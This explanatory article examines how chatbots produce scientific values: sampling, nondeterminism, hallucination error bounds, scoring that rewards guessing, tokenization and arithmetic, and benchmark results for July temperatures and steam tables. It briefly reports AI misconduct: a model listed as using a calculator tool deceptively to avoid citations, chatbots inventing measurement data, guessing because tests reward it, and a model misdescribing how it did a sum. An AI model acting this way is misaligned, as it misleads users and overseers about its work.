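# The reliability of AI chatbots as a source of scientific data

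## What happens when a chatbot is asked for a scientific value

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. Many people now use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to look up scientific data. A student types "What is the density of copper?" and gets the answer "8.96 grams per cubic centimetre", which agrees with standard tables. Another student asks for the eight planets' distances from the Sun and orbital periods, and gets a neat table of sixteen numbers in a few seconds.

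Those columns would look just as neat if half the numbers were wrong. To judge them, a reader needs reference values, which are accepted values from a measured or curated source. It also helps to know how the chatbot produced a number, because it can do so in several different ways, each with its own weaknesses.

### Tokens, weights and sampling

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. In *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT*, an introduction for physics teachers, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) compare the model to auto-complete in e-mail. The model handles text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The reply "8.96" might consist of the three tokens "8", "." and "96".

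A language model stores what it learned from its training text in its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. A model has billions to trillions of weights, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and no single one holds the density of copper. Polverini and Gregorcic write that language models are "not database retrieval tools". Training compresses the text and loses detail, and the model composes every answer afresh from what remains. It can still reproduce some phrases word for word, such as the standard wording of Newton's laws, because they recur so often in the training text. The density of copper probably appears often enough to be reproduced exactly too. The density of a little-studied alloy does not, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that such rare, arbitrary facts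 cannot be predicted from patterns in text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the step that yields a single token. The model turns the whole text so far, including the question, into a list of numbers, the vector *h*. Its vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each token *i* has a learned vector *w*ᵢ of its own. The model scores the token by how well the two vectors match:

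*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is a learned constant for that token. A second formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The program then samples a token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

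The tutorial illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, which have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Its tokens stand for the actions of a customer-service program, but the arithmetic is the same for digits. Suppose the reply so far reads "The density of copper is 8." and the four candidates are "96", "94", "92" and "89". Their probabilities at three temperatures are as follows.

| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
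|---|---|---|---|
| "96" | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| "94" | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| "92" | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| "89" | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, a chatbot asked for the density a hundred times would answer 8.96 about 64 times and give some other value about 36 times. Lowering the temperature makes the program more likely to choose the most probable token, and at zero it normally chooses that token at every step.

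For a familiar metal like copper, a real model would presumably give the right digits a much higher probability than this toy model does. How much one continuation dominates the others depends on the subject. In May 2023 Polverini and Gregorcic gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the opening "In physics, force is", and the word "interaction" dominated the list of continuations. After "In law, force is", the leading word was "power", but it did not dominate in the same way, so the legal sentence would vary more at the same temperature.

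Each token also constrains the ones after it. Once the chatbot has written "8." as the start of a density, the value it gives will be between 8 and 9, and any calculation later in the reply is likely to use that value.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Random sampling alone can make a chatbot answer the same question correctly in one chat and incorrectly in another. In May 2023, Polverini and Gregorcic asked ChatGPT-4 eight times, in a new chat each time, which of two bodies with different masses but the same kinetic energy has the larger momentum. The heavier one does, because momentum equals √(2*mK*) for mass *m* and kinetic energy *K*. Four replies gave that answer, and the other four chose the lighter body. Eight runs of a 2023 model are no guide to error rates in late 2026, but repeating a question in new chats is still the simplest way to see the variation.

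Setting a chatbot's temperature to zero should make it give the same reply each time it gets the same request, but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

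The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order of the additions, so the tokens' scores shift very slightly from one run to the next. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. With routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

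For scientific values, near-ties between possible tokens matter most. Across several models and processors, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these computing effects were negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. If that also holds for digits, a chatbot should give the same value for a famous constant nearly every time, while its answers for an obscure one should vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer outputs varied more between runs, so a table of sixteen orbital values may vary more than a single density.

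A chatbot does not always use the same model to answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may replace the model behind an unchanged name without announcing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router inside ChatGPT that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length, and a smaller model that takes over once a user reaches the usage limit. Two students who ask the same question on the same afternoon could therefore get answers from different models. A test result means little without the name of the model and the date.

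A repeatable answer can still be inaccurate. Hydari and Iqbal show that even sampled text is identical each time if the model, the input, the computing conditions and the seed (the number that starts the random draws) stay the same. If a chatbot gave a wrong density under those conditions, it would give the same wrong value every time.

### Four routes to a number

Everything so far concerns a model working without search, code or a database. A number that it produces from its training alone is a recalled value. According to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT answers from its training whenever search is off.

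A model can also work a number out in text. Asked for the mass of a copper cube 3 cm on a side, it may write that the volume is 27 cm³ and multiply by the density, 8.96 g/cm³, to get 241.92 grams. It generates the digits of that product token by token. Polverini and Gregorcic noted that in summer 2023 ChatGPT-4 could not reliably multiply four-digit numbers this way. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training that teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Such checking can catch a mistake in the multiplication, but it is less likely to catch one in the density, which the model still recalls rather than calculates.

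On the code route, the chatbot writes and runs a short program to do the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT does this in Python for some tasks, and that the Python environment cannot access the web. The constants in the program must therefore come from the user, an attached source, an earlier search or the model's own recall. If the model supplies 8.69 instead of 8.96, the program multiplies correctly but prints 234.63 grams, which is 3 per cent too low.

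A chatbot can also copy the number from a web page, a database or a file. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. A question about the density of copper hardly would, so it may not trigger a search. The same page warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. OpenAI also cautions that ChatGPT may not reliably extract exact values from scanned pages or pictures of tables in a user's own file.

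One reply can combine all four routes. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes two 2025 models that searched the web and ran Python during their chains of thought. To make a table of the planets, such a model might copy the distances from a web page, compute most of the periods from them and fill in the last row by recall, and the sixteen numbers would look alike on the screen.

Users often cannot tell how a chatbot obtained a number. OpenAI advises people to look for the search icon in the input bar and for cited sources in the reply, and users can sometimes read the code, but these signs are incomplete. The commentator thezvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, described o3's use of Python in ChatGPT as "both visible and invisible" to the user. Visible tool use can also mislead. OpenAI lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours of an earlier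 model, GPT-5.1 Thinking.

Whether a model searches for a value or answers from what it learned in training also depends on the application. OpenAI's *Web search* explains that developers who build applications on OpenAI's models have to turn on web search themselves. A homework app may therefore answer without searching, even when ChatGPT, using the same model, would look up the answer.

### Four faults

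The most obvious fault is a wrong value. If a chatbot gives the density of copper as 9.86 g/cm³, a reader can measure the error by subtracting the reference value.

A chatbot may also give a value for something that has none. Carbon dioxide has no melting point at ordinary atmospheric pressure, because dry ice turns straight into gas. Carbon-12 has no half-life, because it is stable. A chatbot asked for either value should explain why there is none, and any number it gives is wrong, however reasonable it looks. A test that only compares answers with reference values will miss this error, because there is no reference value to compare with.

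A chatbot's numbers are internally inconsistent when they cannot all be true. For example, a chatbot might list Mars's nearest distance from the Sun as 1.38 astronomical units (one unit is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun), its farthest as 1.67, and its semi-major axis as 1.60. The semi-major axis is by definition the average of the nearest and farthest distances, which here is 1.525. A reader can therefore tell without a reference book that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one.

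A chatbot may also give fabricated values, which are numbers presented as data but not based on any source, measurement or calculation. For example, a student asks for the masses and volumes of ten copper cylinders as measured in a laboratory, and the chatbot supplies ten rows of figures with a little realistic scatter, although no cylinders were measured. The average density may be exactly 8.96 g/cm³, the density of copper, but the table is still false because it presents invented figures as measurements. The same ten rows would be harmless if the student had asked for practice data and the reply had labelled them as invented. OpenAI lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the false outputs of ChatGPT, and invented measurements are their numerical counterpart.

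### RMSE, bias and repeat spread

When a test covers many values, researchers summarise the errors in a few numbers. The example below compares rounded reference densities of five metals with hypothetical chatbot answers, all in grams per cubic centimetre.

| Metal | Reference value | Chatbot's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 2.70 | 2.80 | +0.10 |
| Iron | 7.87 | 7.77 | −0.10 |
| Copper | 8.96 | 9.16 | +0.20 |
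| Silver | 10.49 | 10.49 | 0.00 |
| Lead | 11.34 | 12.14 | +0.80 |

Bias is the average signed error. The five errors add up to +1.00, so the bias is +0.20, which means these answers are too high on average. Positive and negative errors cancel in this sum, so a chatbot that was 1.00 too high on one metal and 1.00 too low on another would have no bias.

Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, does not allow that cancellation. One squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

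RMSE = √[(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.64) / 5] = √0.14 ≈ 0.37

The RMSE is the typical size of an error, with large errors weighted more heavily. Lead alone contributes 0.64 of the 0.70 total of squared errors, and without it the RMSE would fall to 0.12. A high RMSE can therefore mean that many answers are somewhat off or that a few are badly off, and the individual errors are needed to tell which. RMSE also has the same unit as the quantity measured, so an RMSE of 0.37 grams per cubic centimetre cannot be compared with an RMSE for melting points in degrees.

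Repeat spread is how much the answers vary when someone asks the same question many times. Suppose that five requests for the density of lead return 12.14, 12.10, 12.14, 12.18 and 12.14. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is only about 0.03, but their average is 0.80 above the reference value. A student who asked five times to make sure would therefore become more confident in a wrong number.

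## Why a wrong number can look right

A student who asks a chatbot for the density of a little-known copper alloy may get the answer 8.73 g/cm³. The unit is right, most copper alloys have densities near this value, and reference tables often give two decimal places. A model can learn all of that from text that never mentions this alloy's density.

### How training produces a plausible number

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text. After each prediction, the training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 90 per cent gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 4.61. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty.

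Thousands of sentences about the densities of metals contain a digit, a decimal point, two more digits and "g/cm³". The model soon learns to give this format a high probability, even for a metal that never appeared in its training text. It also learns the usual size, since the first digit for a copper alloy is nearly always 7 or 8. The last two digits differ from alloy to alloy and are hard to learn without text about the alloy in question. Where that text is missing, the model keeps its average penalty in training lowest by spreading its probability over all the plausible digits. The chatbot then picks one of them at random.

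The penalty also ignores how close a wrong token is to the right one. If the correct digits are "73", the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to "73", so favouring "72" over "15" does not reduce it. The model's answers are close to the right value only as far as patterns in the text make nearby values more likely.

Suppose the true density is equally likely to be any of the hundred values from 8.00 to 8.99 g/cm³, and the model picks its answer at random from the same hundred. It will be exactly right once in a hundred tries on average. But its average error will be only 0.33 g/cm³, or about 4 per cent, so even its wrong answers will look plausible.

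Dates show the same effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint from OpenAI by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, describes a test of the model DeepSeek-V3 on 11 May 2025. The researchers asked three times for Kalai's birthday as a day and a month, and told the model to answer only if it knew. It replied 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are real dates in the requested format, but none falls in autumn, when Kalai was born.

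### A floor on the error rate

Kalai and his co-authors derived a minimum error rate for base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 preprint extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

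The proof turns a model that writes answers into a judge of answers. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. The model's error rate when it writes then obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile misjudged) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

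where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent, and pretraining pushes a model towards the same kind of match.

The alloy example, with one right density and 99 wrong ones, is a simple check on the formula. The model gives each density a probability of 1 per cent. This is below the threshold of 1/99, or about 1.01 per cent, so the judge rejects all hundred, including the right one. It therefore misjudges all of the true half of the pile and none of the false half, an error rate of ½. The formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/99 − 0, or about 0.99, which matches the model's actual error rate of 99 in 100.

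The number of facts as hopeless as this one depends on how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that from the facts that appear only once. Suppose a text contains ten statements of density: four about copper, three about iron and one each about three alloys. Three of the ten are about a material that appears only once, so by Turing's method there is about a 30 per cent chance that the next such statement will be about a material the text has not covered.

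For arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99 per cent

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the fraction of them whose question appears exactly once, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, *s* at 20 per cent, 99 wrong answers to each question and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.200 − 0.020 − 0.015 = 0.165, so the base model must get at least 16.5 per cent of its answers wrong. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model gets at most 20 per cent wrong, so the bound is close to what is achievable.

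When *N* is large and there are many possible wrong answers, the corrections nearly vanish. Kalai and colleagues therefore say simply that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so *s* is close to zero and the formula sets no floor on the error rate. The same is presumably true of the density of copper. The formula is no help for a small collection of facts. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the floor is below zero unless nearly every fact appears only once.

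Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small models that they could control completely. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off facts in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Four language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, both from 2019, showed the same trend on invented biographies. The strength of the effect varied with the model and the data, so the share of one-off facts in a chatbot's training data is not enough to calculate its error rate.

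The same experiments support the role of calibration. When the researchers repeated 5 per cent of the training examples ten times towards the end of training, T5-Small became overconfident about those examples and produced roughly 40 per cent fewer false statements. It drew less often on uncertain facts, for which true and false versions are hard to tell apart.

### Objections to the bound

Scientific values can often be estimated from related ones. Copper has a density of 8.96 g/cm³ and nickel 8.91, so an alloy of the two almost certainly has a density near 8.9, and a model could learn to estimate it without having seen it. The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, which is much closer to true for birthdays than for densities.

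The bound also counts every error alike, which OpenAI's preprint lists as a limitation. An answer of 8.95 for copper's density counts as just as wrong as one of 2.70. The bound concerns how often a model is wrong and gives no RMSE.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out the assumptions behind the original version of the theorem. One is that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. Calculated values break this assumption. The text probably never mentions that a copper cube 3.1 cm on a side has a mass of 266.93 grams, but a model that can multiply can calculate that this figure is more likely than 300. However, Das and Srivastava also strengthened the result within the same framework. They proved that a model that produces statements from outside its training text will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated.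 More training data alone does not prevent these errors.

How often a fact appears in the training data does not fully explain chatbots' errors. Scientific articles turn up in many reference lists, so few of their titles should appear only once in the data, yet chatbots have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network stores such titles poorly. It could presumably store a much-quoted melting point poorly too.

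Finally, the floor applies to base models, which developers can train further. OpenAI's preprint points out that a program would never hallucinate (state a plausible falsehood) if it had a list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Such a program is deliberately miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. Later training could make a chatbot behave more like this, so the persistence of wrong numbers needs a second explanation.

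### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right about a density, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores. Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

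Comparing models by accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. Although o4-mini had the higher accuracy, it made almost four times as many errors.

Kalai and his co-authors propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2.

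When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, it almost entirely stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, but its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. A student who types "just give me a number" may likewise get a few more correct answers and many more wrong ones.

It is still uncertain how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the theory includes both missing knowledge and rewarded guessing as causes but does not separate them by experiment. The SimpleQA figures suggest that both matter, because GPT-5-mini could decline to answer when allowed to, but could not answer most of the questions correctly under either instruction.

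### How a model reads and adds numbers

Even a model that has the right facts can make mistakes when it writes or combines them, because tokens do not correspond neatly to quantities. The program that cuts text into tokens is called a tokenizer, and the one OpenAI published for GPT-4 splits a string of digits from the left into groups of up to three. Copper's melting point of 1084.62 °C becomes "108", "4", "." and "62", so the first token is the same whether the number is 108 or 1084. Almost equal numbers may also share few tokens. For example, 999.9 begins with "999", while 1000.1 begins with "100" and "0". Some other models give each digit its own token, which avoids the uneven groups but makes numbers take up more tokens.

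Uneven groups make addition awkward. In 1234 + 567, 1234 splits into "123" and "4", while 567 stays whole. The token "123" therefore stands for 1230, and the model has to work out from the surrounding tokens which digits line up.

Researchers have studied how models add by tracing and altering the signals inside them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reviews one such study, in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic followed Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, as it added 36 and 59. They found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the process they had traced.

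In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the model represents a number partly by its size and partly by positions on circles, like the hands of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6, and adding 59 moves the hand nine marks to 5, the last digit of 95. *Modular Arithmetic* found separate circuits (small groups of connected components) for separate digit positions, and confirmed their role by interfering with them.

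If models do work in these ways, a fault should produce a close answer with a wrong digit. A fault in the last-digit pathway would turn 95 into 94 or 96, which is still about the right size. A fault in the circuit for the tens might produce 85, with a correct last digit. If a program added at random, readers would notice its errors much sooner.

Long multiplications leave more room for wrong numbers that look right. The product of 4,827 and 6,193 is 29,893,611. Rounding the factors to 4,800 and 6,200 gives about 29.8 million, and multiplying their original last digits, 7 × 3 = 21, gives the final 1. The middle digits depend on many smaller products and the carries between them. A model that writes from left to right must write the first digits before any of those steps. It could easily produce 29,846,611, which has the right length, the right first three digits and the right ending, and is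 off by less than 0.2 per cent.

The experiments on addition used simple sums and older models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how models do arithmetic as an open problem, so it is plausible but not established that these pathways cause a particular wrong digit in a current chatbot's answer.

### Why decimal places prove nothing

In a laboratory report, the number of digits indicates how precise the measurement was. Someone who writes 8.96 g/cm³ normally means that the value lies between about 8.955 and 8.965, and someone with a cruder balance would write 9.0. The number of digits in a chatbot's answer depends instead on the style of its training text and the wording of the question. If a student asks for six decimal places, the chatbot will often give them, even if no measurement supports that precision.

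Each extra digit is another chance to be wrong, but all the digits look equally reliable on the screen. Suppose a calibrated model writes a density one digit at a time and gives its chosen digits probabilities of 95, 70, 30 and 10 per cent. The chance that the first digit is right is 95 per cent. The chance that the first two are both right is 0.95 × 0.70, or 67 per cent. For the first three it is 20 per cent, and for all four it is 2 per cent.

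Readers don't normally see these probabilities, which may be less trustworthy in a finished chatbot than in a base model. A comparison reprinted in OpenAI's preprint shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

Scoring rules may also encourage chatbots to give more digits than they have a basis for. Kalai and his co-authors observe that a person bluffing in an exam writes "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. For a density, the honest reply might be "about 9 g/cm³". A test that accepts only 8.96 gives that reply no credit. A guess to two decimal places might earn credit, but it can also produce a wrong value such as 8.94.

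A calculation can produce more digits than its inputs justify. With a misremembered density of 8.69 g/cm³, the mass of the 3.1 cm copper cube comes out at 258.88379 grams instead of 266.93. The multiplication is correct, but only the first of the eight digits is right.

### What reasoning, code and abstention can fix

Written reasoning helps most when the model has the facts but mishandles them. In ten trials in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted reliably. Writing out the digits and carries in a long multiplication helps for the same reason. Code goes further and removes most arithmetic errors, but neither code nor reasoning can supply a density that the model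 never learned. OpenAI nevertheless reports fewer hallucinations from GPT-5 than from earlier models, especially when GPT-5 reasons.

When a model lacks a fact, it should search for it or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for declining in February 2026. Four models each answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether their own two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The researchers published accuracy and a score that subtracts one point per error, so the difference between the two is roughly the share of wrong answers.

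| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also removed some correct answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it in all four cases. The remaining errors include those where a model gave the same wrong answer twice. SimpleQA marks answers only as correct or incorrect, so the figures do not show how large the remaining numerical errors were.

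In the same experiment, models without a check of this sort were strongly overconfident. In one version, declining a question earned three quarters of a point, which creates the same incentive as a three-point penalty for errors. All four models scored less than they would have by declining every question.

Newer models answer more questions correctly, but they have not always become more likely to decline a question they can't answer. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on a knowledge test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, then a record for the test. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten instead of declining.

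A model that declines more questions also withholds more correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated model may have to refuse an impractically large share of questions to become highly reliable, because its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones sharply enough. If a model is 60 per cent sure of each of a hundred densities and sixty are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But it cannot tell which sixty are right, so it can avoid the forty errors only by withholding all hundred answers.

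## How accurate recalled values are when compared with reference data

Several research groups have measured how far recalled values lie from reference values, because a test like SimpleQA doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. It would count a July temperature that is half a degree off as wrong, just like one that is twelve degrees off, even though only the first is useful for planning a trip.

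### July temperatures at 15,395 places

Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked language models for the average July air temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. The prompt gave the coordinates and, where a mapping service could supply them, the country, region and nearest city. The researchers told the models to reply with only a single number and gave them no search or other tools. They asked each model ten times per point and averaged the replies. Their reference values came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical weather model.

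OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had the lowest RMSE, at 3.49 °C. Most models fell between 3 and 6 °C. ClimateGPT 70B had the highest, at 10.20 °C, although its developers had trained it specifically on climate texts. On a map, GPT-5's answers look right at first glance, with hot subtropical deserts, cooler mountains and a cold far north. The large errors are at high altitude, both for GPT-5 and for GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

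| Altitude | Share of points | GPT-5 RMSE (°C) | GPT-5 bias (°C) | GPT-OSS 120B RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.93 | −0.14 | 3.07 |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.30 | +0.61 | 3.27 |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.11 | +1.50 | 3.44 |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.23 | +3.76 | 4.28 |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.49 | +7.27 | 5.58 |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.66 | +10.64 | 7.37 |
| 3,000–3,500 m | 0.6% | 12.44 | +10.92 | 9.45 |
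| 3,500–4,000 m | 0.5% | 11.24 | +8.58 | 10.29 |
| Above 4,000 m | 1.5% | 11.29 | +9.47 | 9.47 |

GPT-5's overall RMSE of 3.49 °C is a poor guide to its error almost everywhere. About a tenth of the points lie above 1,500 metres, and they account for roughly two thirds of its squared error. Below that height, its RMSE is about 2.2 °C. GPT-5 is more accurate than GPT-OSS 120B in the lowlands but less accurate at every level above 1,500 metres.

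Nearly all of GPT-5's error in the high mountains comes from answers that are too warm, possibly because texts about a mountain region mostly describe its towns, which lie in the valleys. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C for every kilometre of height, so an answer that is 10.6 °C too warm would be about right for a place 1,600 metres lower. Naming the nearest city in the prompt may have made the error worse. Part of the gap may also come from the reference values, because ERA5 gives one temperature for an area tens of kilometres across, which can contain both a summit and a valley floor.

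The article's text says that all the GPT-5 models gave temperatures that were too low, but its table lists a bias of +0.88 °C for GPT-5 itself. The table is presumably right, because the biases for the altitude bands average nearly the same figure.

Thirteen of the model configurations also answered from coordinates alone, without place names. Kuznetsov and colleagues put the average increase in RMSE at 27 per cent, though the thirteen pairs of figures in their table give an average of only 18 per cent. Six configurations got worse by between 22 and 57 per cent, among them GPT-5-mini, whose RMSE rose from 3.68 to 5.57 °C. The other seven, whose errors were already above 5.5 °C with place names, barely changed. The better models apparently relied on place names, which the weaker ones made little use of. The researchers did not run GPT-5 without place names.

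They also asked the models how much July had warmed at each point between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5. But its local values had almost no correlation with those in ERA5, so they didn't show which places had warmed more than others. Mistral Small 3.1, a smaller model from the French company Mistral, gave about 0.8 °C almost everywhere. The researchers suggest the models did poorly on local trends because these rarely appear in print outside scientific publications, while the global figure is widely reported.

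Someone who asks a chatbot once would probably see somewhat larger errors than these, because the study averaged ten replies, which removes much of the random scatter. The prompt also did not allow written reasoning or "I don't know", and the researchers repeated any request that did not return a number. The overall RMSE counts every grid point equally, but the points are closer together towards the poles, so the far north has more weight than its area justifies.

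### Steam tables

Engineering textbooks print tables of the properties of steam at many temperatures and pressures. *THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) asked six models 110 questions about such properties, including the enthalpy (roughly, the energy content per kilogram) of water at 400 °C and 5 megapascals. The reference values came from CoolProp, a free program that computes them from established equations. The models had no tools but could reason at length before answering, so they partly worked out some values instead of purely recalling them.

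In the March 2026 test, average scores over three runs were 97.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97.8 for GPT-5.4, 96.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 91.8 for Grok 4, 90.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2 for MiniMax M2.5. The scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 percentage points or less.

These scores probably overstate accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it was within 2 per cent of the reference value or within 0.5 of it in the question's unit, whichever was more lenient. For enthalpies in the thousands, the 2 per cent rule applies and is reasonable. But at 402 °C and 25.3 megapascals, a kilogram of water takes up 0.006 cubic metres, so an answer of 0.4 would pass under the 0.5 rule. The entropy at that point is 5.15 kJ/(kg·K), so an error of 9 per cent would also pass. Düzkar noticed the problem for efficiencies and tightened the rule for them, but describes no such change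 for volumes or entropies.

Physical constants can be marked much more strictly. Under the rules in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a shortened value of an exact constant, such as the speed of light, passes, but a value with one altered digit fails. An audit of that test found that the program reading the answers had dropped the exponents, which would turn 6.626 × 10⁻³⁴ into 6.626. A low score can therefore result from an error in the marking program.

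The models were least accurate on supercritical water in Düzkar's lookups. Above 373.95 °C and 22.064 megapascals, water no longer separates into liquid and vapour, and near that point its properties change very steeply. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the ten supercritical questions, with 89.5 per cent, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 45.0 per cent. At 402 °C and 25.3 megapascals, one model gave an enthalpy of 1,887 kJ/kg, which is 27 per cent below the reference value of 2,585.8 kJ/kg.

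Düzkar's explanation is that the models have memorised the entries in textbook tables, which typically come at round pressures such as 10, 15 and 20 megapascals, and estimate the values in between. These estimates are accurate where a property changes gradually. Even a rough estimate will be close if the enthalpy rises by 20 kJ/kg between two entries, but a straight-line estimate can be off by hundreds of kJ/kg if it rises by 1,000.

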